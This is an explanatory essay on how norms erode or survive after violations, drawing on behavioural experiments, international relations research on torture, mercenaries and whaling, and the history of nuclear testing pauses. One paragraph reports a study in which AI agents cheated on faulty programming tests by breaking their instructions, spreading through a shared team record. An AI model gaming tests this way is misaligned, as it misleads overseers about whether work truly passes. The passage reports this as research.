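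Compliance still eroded quickly when participants had no social tie to the peers they observed. They copied peers who broke the norm and ignored those who obeyed it. When they felt close to their peers, they followed both kinds of example, and the erosion stopped. An earlier version of the paper, *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, attributes the decline to changed beliefs about the norm, mainly among people who had obeyed it at first. A breach can therefore weaken a norm even when it doesn't make compliance more dangerous or expensive.

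In both experiments, people gave more weight to the conduct of those they identified with. In the Gino experiment, this made a breach more damaging when the violator was someone close. In the experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues, closeness also gave good examples an influence that they otherwise lacked. If Birch regards both Alder and Cedar as peers, Alder's breach may tempt it, but Cedar's continued restraint gives it a reason to hold off. Birch must be able to see that restraint, however, and a laboratory that quietly declines to do an experiment is much less conspicuous than one that presents a new virus at a conference.

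### Finding out what others approve of

People sometimes obey a norm they privately reject because they expect others to disapprove if they break it. A public event can change that expectation quickly. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election. They offered people money to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. People were less likely to accept if they thought a surveyor would see their answer than if they thought it was anonymous.

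Bursztyn and colleagues report that that gap disappeared when participants came to think Trump was more popular, either from information the researchers gave them or from the election result itself. This suggests that participants had become less afraid of disapproval, whether or not they had changed their minds about immigration.

A second experiment showed that they had some reason to be less afraid. Its participants decided how to divide a sum of money with another person, and the researchers used the split to measure how harshly they judged that person. Participants were more lenient towards someone who had publicly expressed a view they disagreed with if most people around that person shared the view. They were no more lenient if the person had held the view only in private, so they seem to have treated a view's popularity as an excuse for expressing it publicly.

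A norm that depends on fear of disapproval may look strong until someone tests it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is difficult to tell from outside whether a norm still reflects people's attitudes or has persisted after those attitudes changed. An election settles the matter by revealing the preferences of millions of people at once, whereas an open breach shows only that one actor was willing to break the rule. Others learn more from the response to the breach. If Alder presents its virus and nobody objects, Birch may conclude that the disapproval it feared was never there.

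Signs of approval can affect software as well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking its instructions. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Some agents may have cheated because the record showed them how to pass the test, rather than because cheating seemed to be allowed. Most of the experiments used a single model,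 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid also tested, never cheated. The results may not apply to companies, which have owners, reputations and legal duties that these programs lack.

### Whether a minority can bring a norm back

If a few people can undermine a norm, a few committed people might also restore one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues let groups settle on an arbitrary convention, then had accomplices in each group keep using a different one. The accomplices consistently overturned the convention when they made up more than about a quarter of the group, but failed when they were fewer. Standard economic theory would require 51 per cent, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

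Safety norms are harder to restore than arbitrary conventions because a laboratory may still want to make a dangerous virus after all the others have stopped, whereas nobody benefits from holding out against a convention that everyone else has adopted.

In a public goods game, a committed minority can revive cooperation among conditional cooperators, but it may need some way to restrain free riders if it is to avoid losing out. Suppose cooperation has broken down in a group of four, and one member starts contributing all 20 tokens in every round. If the other three match the average contribution of their fellow members in the previous round, they give 6.7 tokens, then 11.1, then 14.1, and eventually approach the full 20. If one of those three is instead a free rider who gives nothing, the two remaining matchers never give more than 10. The committed member then ends up with 16 tokens a round,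 less than the 20 that everyone would have if nobody contributed, while the free rider gets 36.

### From students to governments and companies

The decline of cooperation without punishment is probably the safest of these results to apply to larger actors, because researchers have seen it so often and because more than one motive can produce it. Students who played once and anonymously had nothing to gain by matching the others, so they probably did it out of fairness or a dislike of being exploited. A company's directors may not share those feelings, but in an assurance game they would match the others too, out of self-interest.

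The results on punishment are harder to apply, because punishing someone in the Zurich experiment was cheap. A player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 44 tokens, 12 more than by contributing everything too. If each of the other three paid one token to punish the free rider, the free rider lost 13.2 tokens, which was more than the 12 gained by not contributing. Few governments or companies can cancel a rival's whole gain while giving up so little themselves, especially when the gain is a lasting technical lead.

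Punishing was also safe, because players never learned who had punished them and so could not take revenge on a particular person. A government that imposes sanctions, or a company that stops working with a competitor, acts under its own name and has to expect a response. Players also did not see the penalties that others received, so the experiment leaves open whether punishing one violator reassures everyone else. That matters a great deal when a norm has only a handful of parties.

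Governments and companies can talk to each other, which is one advantage the students did not have. A real violator can explain itself, apologise or promise to stop, and the other parties can say what they will do if it continues. They can also announce that they will keep to the norm, which could give compliance some of the visibility that breaches get automatically.

Among states, the effect of group membership may even be reversed. In the Gino experiment, a rival's cheating did the participants no harm, so they could respond by behaving better than the rival. When an enemy resumes weapons tests, a state faces a new danger, and its leaders may feel compelled to test weapons too, however much they despise the example. A breach by an ally would be less frightening but harder to condemn.

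## Why some international norms survive violation by powerful states

The norms that international relations scholars study are sometimes broken by governments too powerful to punish easily. Most of these norms appear in treaties or UN resolutions, which gives them more legal backing than a research pause or a company's promise. But no international police force makes powerful states obey, so these norms also depend on expectation and disapproval.

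### Whether norms die at all

Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, traced the decay of norms to unpunished violations. Each one encourages the next until violation is more common than compliance, much as in Granovetter's cascades. Eventually, people no longer describe the new practice as a violation.

Ryder McKeown, by contrast, argued in 2009 that George W. Bush's administration had campaigned against the norm on torture as well as violating it when the United States tortured prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He called this process "norm regress". Opponents of land mines had recast a military question as a humanitarian one, and the administration recast torture from a humanitarian question to a military one. McKeown held that openly disputing a norm harms it more than breaking it and denying the breach. He expected further torture by liberal states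 to endanger the international ban.

In a review on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter liked the idea of McKeown's article but doubted his evidence. He relied heavily on the apathy of the American public, whereas she thought the reactions of other governments were the right measure of an international norm. She also asked whether a respected state that tortures might lose its own moral authority and leave the norm unharmed.

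In *Why norms rarely die*, Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argue that scholars have mistaken other kinds of change for the death of norms. A norm can become obsolete, give way to a different norm, or survive in modified form. It is resilient because it belongs to a larger structure of norms, which remains when compliance with one of them falls. In their view, a norm dies only if the whole area of social life it regulates vanishes, as presumably happened with duelling and its etiquette.

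Panke and Petersohn look at whether states comply with a norm, while Percy and Sandholtz call a norm dead only if it has ceased to exist "in any form". A state deciding whether to keep a norm after a rival's breach will care more about compliance, because it gains little from a norm that still exists but restrains nobody.

### Mercenaries and the value of looking away

Both sides cite the ban on mercenaries as evidence. In the 1960s and 1970s, hired soldiers fought in the civil wars in Congo and Angola, and the UN condemned them. States later came to accept private companies that guard people and buildings in war zones, but not companies that sell offensive combat. The Montreux Document of 2008, which reflects that distinction, has more than 50 members. So far, the ban has been modified in the way Percy and Sandholtz describe.

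Combat contractors then returned. Petersohn's *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* counts eleven contracts between 2013 and 2019. Nigeria hired about 100 men to help fight the armed group Boko Haram, Russia used the Wagner Group in Syria and Ukraine, and the United Arab Emirates sent Colombians to Yemen. None of these governments tried to change the norm. Nigeria's president called his fighters "technicians", and a spokeswoman for South Africa's defence ministry denied knowing that the company employing them was in Nigeria.

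Petersohn explains this as a game between states that benefit from the ban and states that benefit little, such as a government losing to rebels. The first group wants everyone to comply. Once a violation has happened, they would rather ignore it quietly than punish it, because punishment is burdensome. But they would rather punish it than be seen doing nothing. Violators and compliant states therefore both want to keep public attention low, and they maintain what Petersohn calls a "compliance façade". The Nigerian contract drew very little attention, with 17 reports in a news database compared with 465 on Blackwater, the American company whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007.

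Petersohn co-wrote the 2012 article that counted this norm among those disappearing, but his later analysis depends on the norm still existing, since governments would otherwise have nothing to hide. The norm is probably best described as eroding, because states profess it while some of them ignore it.

When a state breaks a norm openly, the other parties can't pretend not to know. They must either impose a penalty or let everyone see that they won't. Publicity can therefore lead to the enforcement that Petersohn predicts or the damage that McKeown feared, depending on how they respond.

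### When a dispute over application becomes a dispute over validity

A government that publicly breaks a norm usually offers a reason. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that whether the reason challenges the norm's validity or only its application to the case at hand matters more than the fact of a dispute. They regard disputes over application as normal and often helpful, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case. They expect more of these disputes when a norm is abstract, or when it requires states to act rather than refrain from acting.

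The "responsibility to protect" is an abstract norm that requires action. In 2005 the members of the UN agreed that every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that the international community should step in if a state massively failed to do so. Three years later a cyclone struck Myanmar, and its military government refused foreign help. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, invoked the new norm, but other governments rejected his interpretation. The dispute established that the norm did not cover natural disasters unless the government itself was responsible for mass harm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude that the dispute strengthened the norm by clarifying its limits. In 2009 the UN General Assembly chose to implement the norm rather than renegotiate it.

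They interpret the disagreements over Libya and Syria in the same way, which seems generous. The UN Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011 but could not agree on how to respond to the killing in Syria. A duty protects few people if states fail to perform it in such a case, even if no government disputes it in principle. A state that privately rejects a norm may also find it easier to argue in each case that the norm doesn't apply than to reject it openly.

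Disputes about whaling also began over how to apply the rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial hunting, with exceptions for science and for indigenous peoples who live partly on whales. All commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade, under the threat of American trade sanctions. Governments and campaigners then argued about the exceptions. For example, it was unclear whether the Makah people of the United States qualified, because they had not hunted whales for 70 years after industrial whalers wiped out the local population. Japan worked hard to show that its scientific hunts were legal.

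During the 1990s, whaling states and their supporters began to attack the ban itself. They claimed a right to use natural resources sustainably, and several Caribbean and African governments objected to Western campaigners deciding what other people may eat. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a vote on a declaration against the ban, though it lacked the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules.

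Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two main reasons for the change. Campaigners had refused to compromise, attacked whaling ships and pressed for sanctions, which turned an industry of little economic value into a matter of national principle. The commission also had no body to rule on disputes, so they never ended. Their account suggests a third reason. Supporters had justified the ban as a temporary measure while scientists were unsure how many whales were left. When scientists later judged some populations to be safe, anti-whaling states blocked or delayed proposals to reopen hunting. A moratorium with a stated reason but no agreed way to end gives its opponents an argument against the whole norm.

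No cascade of violations followed. Norway and Iceland, which had formally objected to the ban, caught a total of 516 minke whales in 2012. But people in the whaling countries were eating less whale meat, so the small catch may reflect weak demand more than respect for the ban. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. The ruling settled an important question about how the ban applied, but by then the dispute over whether the ban was valid was far advanced. Japan was also free to leave the commission, and in 2019 it did, giving up Antarctic whaling and resuming commercial hunting in its own waters.

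Bailey (2008), in *Arrested Development*, argues instead that the whaling ban never became an established norm because it was ambiguous, conflicted with other powerful norms and had no community of experts supporting it. If she is right, whaling is evidence about how norms fail to become established rather than how established ones decline.

### One powerful state, two results

The United States made two main challenges to international rules after September 2001 but won only the one over self-defence, which suggests that power alone does not decide such disputes.

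The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack. Before 2001 most governments thought this right applied only if another state was substantially involved in the attack. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya in response to the bombing of a Berlin nightclub and called the raid self-defence. France and Spain closed their airspace to the American planes, and the UN General Assembly condemned the raid. In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, the United States struck Afghanistan and Sudan. Most American allies supported the strikes or kept quiet, while Russia, China and the Arab League objected.

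After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States claimed a right to attack the Taliban government in Afghanistan for sheltering the group. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time, Russia and China went along, and only a handful of governments openly opposed the war. But most states refused to extend the argument to a wider war on terror. *Norm-instability as a Strategy in International Lawmaking* treats self-defence against non-state groups as a question that international law still cannot conclusively settle.

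The Bush administration first challenged the ban on torture in secret. Government lawyers wrote memos that narrowed the definition of torture, and the CIA waterboarded prisoners and held suspects in secret prisons abroad. In public, Bush said that the United States did not torture. Photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and leaked memos appeared in 2004, and reports of CIA prisons in Europe followed in 2005. The administration withdrew one notorious memo, and European governments mostly kept accepting its assurances. From 2006 the administration openly defended harsh interrogation as a way to prevent attacks. Allies then grew more critical, Spain stopped extraditing suspects, and Dutch soldiers received orders not to hand Afghan prisoners to the Americans. Both candidates for president in 2008 condemned waterboarding. In 2009 Barack Obama ordered the secret prisons closed and restricted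 all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual.

*Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) separates the rule that a state invokes, called the frame, from the action that the state derives from the rule, called the claim. In 2001 the United States stated both clearly by invoking the right of self-defence and describing the military action it was taking, so other states knew what they were accepting. Bush's statements on torture, however, affirmed the rule against torture but did not explain which treatment he thought it allowed. Allies could agree with him without approving waterboarding, and they became much more critical once his administration defended such methods openly.

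The United States had also proposed a right of self-defence that other countries could use, whereas on torture it had tried to keep an exception for itself. Fear of terrorism doesn't explain the difference, because the administration cited it in both disputes. Two cases cannot show which factor mattered most, but they suggest that power alone was not enough to change a norm.

American power still limited what others could do. No foreign government forced the United States to stop torturing prisoners, and a new American president made the final repair to the norm.

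Kutz (2014) argues in *How Norms Die* that professionals such as soldiers are the best guardians of limits on force, because they expect to act consistently over many years, but that in democracies politicians can overrule them when the public panics. He concedes that a norm can lie dormant and revive, and that Obama's order arguably revived this norm.

*How Norms Die: A Response* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) attributes restraint to reciprocity. On this view, governments abandon humanitarian norms when they believe they are fighting to the death or when their enemy ignores the norms, and the conflict with al-Qaeda met both conditions. The argument fits the conditional cooperation seen in the experiments and explains why the torture began, but it explains less well why the United States restored its ban on torture while al-Qaeda was still ignoring humanitarian norms.

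### Rulings and supporting norms

A violation can even leave a norm clearer than before if some institution has the authority to judge it. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) follows this process through four cases of torture. In the 1960s and 1970s, the European human rights bodies examined the treatment of prisoners by Greece and by the United Kingdom in Northern Ireland. They had to define torture before they could decide whether these governments had broken the ban on it. Their definition shaped the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, although their rulings left it uncertain how severe mistreatment had to be to count as torture.

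The UN Committee against Torture later found that Israel and the United States had violated the convention. In 2008, after its disputes with them, it issued a general comment confirming that the ban on torture was absolute, even in emergencies. Lesch concludes that the institutions influenced the norm more than the powerful states that challenged it. The institutions' findings mattered even when they could not be enforced, because later disputes started from a more precise text.

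Norms can also support one another. Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, compare the norm of nuclear disarmament with the norm against assassinating foreign enemies. Disarmament is clustered with the duty not to spread nuclear weapons in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a state that attacks one part of the treaty puts at risk other parts it may value. When dissatisfied governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, they still affirmed the older treaty's importance in the preamble. The norm against assassination is not part of a similar regime, so a state can reinterpret it without endangering a larger bargain.

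A cluster of norms can last even if some of its norms are broken. The nuclear powers, for example, have kept their weapons while the treaty has survived. In the earlier flu example, the laboratories could create a small cluster by tying their pause to the sharing of samples and data. Alder would then have more to lose by breaking the pause, but only if the other laboratories were willing to withhold the samples.

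### The conditions that scholars think matter

*How Norms Die*, by Fazal and Gunitsky, describes two ways that norms end. Some die slowly through small, unpunished infractions, while others die quickly when powerful states stop regarding a practice as legitimate. Fazal and Gunitsky count Russia's annexation of Crimea as one of the small infractions because Russia took only part of Ukraine. Their examples of quick change include the British-led end of the slave trade and the end of colonialism.

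Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, expect a norm to last longer when its supporters are varied. They compare supporters to the assets in an investment portfolio. If every state that backs a ban on war crimes faces the same threat of rebellion, they may all abandon it together. Three laboratories that rely on one funder would face a similar risk.

| Source of the argument | A norm is more likely to survive if | It is more likely to fail if |
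|---|---|---|
| Panke and Petersohn | Its defenders are stronger than its challengers, or it is vague and its surroundings are stable | Its challengers are stronger, it is precise and its surroundings are changing |
| McKeown | Violators deny what they do | Respected states openly dispute the norm |
| Percy and Sandholtz | It belongs to a larger structure of norms | The activity it regulates disappears |
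| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Disputes concern application, and an institution can settle them | Disputes over validity become constant |
| Petersohn | The public notices violations | Other states can ignore violations cheaply |
| Kutz | Professionals who believe in it control policy | Panic lets politicians overrule them |
| Lesch | Institutions judge violations and clarify the rule | Nobody has the authority to do so |
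| Lantis and Wunderlich | It is part of a cohesive, legally established cluster | It stands alone |
| Fazal and Gunitsky | Its supporters punish small infractions | Infractions accumulate, or powerful states withdraw support |
| Simmons and Jo | Many different kinds of actors support it | One shock affects all its supporters alike |

Some of this advice conflicts on precision. Precise rules make violations easier to recognise, and the vagueness of the whaling ban led to years of argument. Yet Panke and Petersohn's later work suggests that a precise rule can break under pressure because nobody can reinterpret it to fit new circumstances. But the torture ban is fairly precise, and it survived a sharp change in circumstances. Panke and Petersohn could reply that its defenders were stronger than its challengers, but that argument is circular unless someone can measure their strength before the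 dispute ends.

Both punishing a violation and leaving it unpunished can weaken a norm. Panke and Petersohn expect unpunished violations to multiply, while the whaling case suggests that sanctions can turn a violator into an opponent of the norm. The damage in that case came from pressure combined with a refusal to compromise and the lack of a neutral judge. A limited penalty after a credible ruling may avoid that damage, much as limited retaliation avoids endless feuds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

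### What would count as evidence that a norm had died

Someone determined to call a norm alive can treat condemnation as a sign that other states still care, and secrecy as a sign that the violator is ashamed. Like excuses, such evidence can make the norm's survival impossible to disprove. Silence is also open to interpretation. Stimmer treats it as indecision while several interpretations compete, but as tacit approval once one of them is clearly winning. Percy and Sandholtz's thesis is especially hard to test because they classify obsolescence, replacement and modification as alternatives to death.

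Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as its parties still describe non-compliance as non-compliance and compliance remains comparatively high. Simmons and Jo find that researchers increasingly combine evidence about rules, behaviour and responses to violations. Both approaches treat what parties say as evidence about a norm's strength, but not as conclusive evidence.

The cases fare differently under these tests. The ban on mercenaries passes if only official statements count, but it does poorly on behaviour and worse on responses, since governments helped to hide at least one violation. Whaling is almost the reverse, with few violations but an open challenge to the rule. The torture ban has the best claim to recovery because the United States changed its policy and gave up methods its own officials had defended as necessary. Support for the ban among Americans was weaker,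 however. In polls cited in the reply to Kutz, most said torture was acceptable in limited cases.

McKeown may have judged too early. He published his article on the "slow death" of the torture norm in 2009, the year Obama banned the practices that had prompted it. Anyone who claims that a norm has survived or collapsed should therefore name a period and the level of compliance that would prove the claim wrong.

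## Two nuclear testing pauses, 1958 to 1961 and since the 1990s

The main nuclear powers have twice stopped testing their weapons without a treaty in force requiring it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began the first pause in late 1958, and it collapsed less than three years later when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The second began in the early 1990s. Five countries have tested during it, but none of the established nuclear powers has openly tested since 1996. Because both pauses involved the same activity and Washington and Moscow were central to each, comparing them helps to show what allows a norm to survive a breach.

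### Three governments stop without a treaty

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with more than twice its expected force. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists soon found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk and children's teeth, and a halt to testing became a popular cause in many countries.

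The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to start theirs, and neither agreed to stop. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that up to 170 land stations and about ten ships would be enough to monitor a ban on all but the smallest explosions. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. Britain made a similar offer.

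The approaching deadline set off a rush of testing. The United States carried out 37 explosions in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and tested twice more after the talks had begun, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that these two tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would still refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped, and the pause survived this breach in its first week because the United States chose not to retaliate.

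Over the next year the promises behind the pause weakened. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension only to the end of the year, and the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December, with the talks stuck, Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume but would give notice first. This publicly revised the American commitment without breaking it, and no American test followed the announcement.

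From January 1960, the Los Alamos laboratory also secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which a nuclear chain reaction began but released less energy than a kilogram of TNT. Eisenhower approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. The other parties did not know about the experiments, so the experiments did not change their expectations. Governments still disagree about whether a ban on testing covers explosions this small.

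France had never joined the pause. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and tested three more over the next 14 months. Ghana froze French assets, Morocco recalled its ambassador, and Nigeria later expelled the French ambassador. None of the three parties to the pause resumed testing in response. France was a newcomer with a few bombs, and its tests did not make the Soviet Union or the United States noticeably less safe.

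### The Soviet resumption

On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series of tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that resuming tests would favour the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. Soviet diplomats meanwhile kept negotiating in Geneva. On 30 August, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It set off the first explosion on 1 September.

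In its announcement, the Soviet Union blamed Western military preparations over Berlin and pointed out that France, a member of NATO, had kept testing. The Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing unless a Western power tested, and France had done so. But France's first test had taken place a year and a half earlier, and the Soviet series was far too large to be just a response to French testing. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest man-made explosion ever, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT.

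On 3 September President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the three governments at least stop testing in the atmosphere, without inspections. Two days later, after the third Soviet explosion and before Khrushchev had replied, Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground. That summer a panel of scientists had told him there was no urgent technical need to test. He told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, that three Soviet tests had left him no choice, and he was worried about how tough Khrushchev looked. The first of these American tests took place in Nevada on 15 September.

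Other governments did little to punish the Soviet Union for resuming tests. Leaders of 25 non-aligned countries opened a summit in Belgrade on the day of the first explosion, and their declaration called for a return to the pause without condemning the Soviet Union by name. In late October the UN General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to ask the Soviet Union not to explode its 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

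Sources differ slightly in how they count simultaneous explosions, but the usual totals show how complete the collapse was.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

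There were 178 tests in 1962, about 50 percent more than in the rush before the pause. The Soviet Union had an advantage at first because it had prepared in secret. The United States could manage only small underground tests in the autumn of 1961 and did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. When Kennedy announced that series in March 1962, he said that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The breach had reduced trust in the Soviet Union somewhat, and it had also discredited the idea of an informal pause.

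### How a partial treaty followed

On 5 August 1963, less than two years after the Soviet resumption, the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty came into force that October.

The collapse of the pause helped produce the treaty. The tests of 1961 and 1962 spread a great deal of fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Both countries had also just completed large series of tests, so they would give up less by stopping than they would have in 1961. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and in July negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text within two weeks. The text was close to what Kennedy and Macmillan had offered in September 1961.

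The negotiators could finish so quickly because they left out underground tests. Each side could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the other's territory, but a small underground one could pass for an earthquake. In 1959, American scientists had worked out that setting off a bomb in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling, would make its seismic signal much weaker. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By 1963 it would accept seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

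So a binding rule replaced the informal one only for tests that were easy to detect and that the parties could do without. Testing moved underground and continued at an average of about 50 explosions a year until 1990, and more than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

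In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev tried to restart the pause by halting Soviet tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and inviting the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and could not be sure of detecting Soviet cheating. The United States tested more than 20 times while the Soviet Union refrained, and Britain and France also kept testing. Gorbachev ended the moratorium in February 1987. Visible restraint can bring back a partner who would prefer a joint halt, as in the assurance game, but the American government at the time preferred to test regardless of what the Soviet Union did. During the moratorium, Gorbachev let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which made later promises about monitoring easier to believe.

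### The second pause begins

The second pause came from separate national decisions. In Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of tests, a mass movement demanded an end to them, and the republic's president closed the site in August 1991. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt that October, and Russia kept extending it after the Soviet Union broke up. France suspended its tests in April 1992. The United States carried out its last test that September, days before a congressional moratorium took effect. Britain, which had been testing at the American site in Nevada, had to stop as well.

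The American law barred underground tests after 30 September 1996, but the ban would lapse if a foreign state tested after that date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). When President Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993, he similarly said that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested first.

China had never agreed to stop, and it tested in October 1993. Clinton ordered preparations but did not test, and a few months later he extended the halt again. China carried out six more tests, the last on 29 July 1996. On paper, the United States was a conditional cooperator that would resume testing if one other country tested, but its real threshold was evidently higher.

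### The French tests of 1995 and 1996

In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. The bargain included a commitment to conclude a complete test ban by 1996 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026). A month later the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end its suspension of nuclear testing and carry out eight tests in French Polynesia by May 1996.

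France's tests drew a much stronger reaction than China's. Protesters in Tahiti set fire to the airport, shoppers in many countries boycotted French wine, and Australia, New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors. The UN General Assembly deplored the tests. France stopped in January 1996 after six explosions. Chirac said his scientists had the data they needed. He had always described the planned number of tests as a maximum, so it is difficult to know how much the protests shortened the series.

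No other country resumed testing in response, and in some ways the norm became stronger. Chirac had said from the start that this series would be the last and that France would then sign a complete ban. The French data would allow computer simulations to replace further tests. In August 1995, during the protests, France and the United States both backed a treaty that would ban even small explosions. France ratified the treaty in 1998 and dismantled its test sites in the Pacific. Chirac had accepted the norm but disputed when it should start to bind France, which made his breach easier to contain than one by a government that claimed a general right to test.

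### A treaty that nearly everyone signed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. India blocked it in the body that had negotiated it, objecting that it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

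The main powers' restraint is therefore still voluntary, but the treaty has changed it in two ways. Countries that sign a treaty are obliged not to defeat its purpose before it comes into force, so a test by the United States, Russia or China would now be harder to defend legally than the Soviet tests of 1961. The treaty also created the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna whose worldwide monitoring network has been operating for years, even though some required ratifications are still missing. The CTBTO can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

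### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan announced six on 28 and 30 May. The established nuclear powers and the UN Security Council condemned both countries, and the United States imposed sanctions. The United States had pressed Pakistan to hold off and offered it aid, but Pakistan responded to India about as quickly as the United States had responded to the Soviet Union in 1961. This time, no other country tested in response. India and Pakistan then each announced that they would not test again, and neither has.

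India's later restraint is better evidence for the norm than American restraint is, because India has more to gain from testing. K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped to run the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that India's hydrogen bomb had exploded with much less force than the government claimed. If he was right, India could presumably fix the design more confidently by testing again. It has not tested again, perhaps because a test would endanger the civilian nuclear trade that the United States and other suppliers opened to it in 2008. That specific penalty may therefore explain much of the restraint that admirers of the treaty attribute to the norm.

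North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The monitoring network detected all six explosions. The Security Council condemned each test and imposed increasingly severe sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favour. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, and by the time it announced a halt in 2018, it had achieved most of what it wanted. No other country resumed testing in response. According to Deep Cuts, an arms control project with American, German and Russian members, North Korea is the only country definitely known to have carried out an explosive test since 1998.

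The Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests all met the condition in the 1992 American law, so since 1998 the law has no longer prevented a president from testing, but each president still declined to. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the American halt to a continuing assessment that the country does not need explosive tests to keep its weapons safe and effective. The halt therefore looks partly like a policy the United States would have followed whatever other countries did.

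### From Russia's withdrawal to a dispute over secret tests

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the autumn of 2023. Russian officials said they were responding to the American failure to ratify and that Russia would test only if the United States did. The withdrawal did not increase the number of tests. Russia remained a signatory, which put it in the same legal position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

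On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said, "I don't wanna be the only country that doesn't test", which is the reasoning of a conditional cooperator who no longer trusts the others to cooperate. He did not make clear what kind of test he meant. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department would carry out any explosion, said a few days later that the planned tests were not nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would take reciprocal measures if the United States tested, and asked his officials whether to begin preparing.

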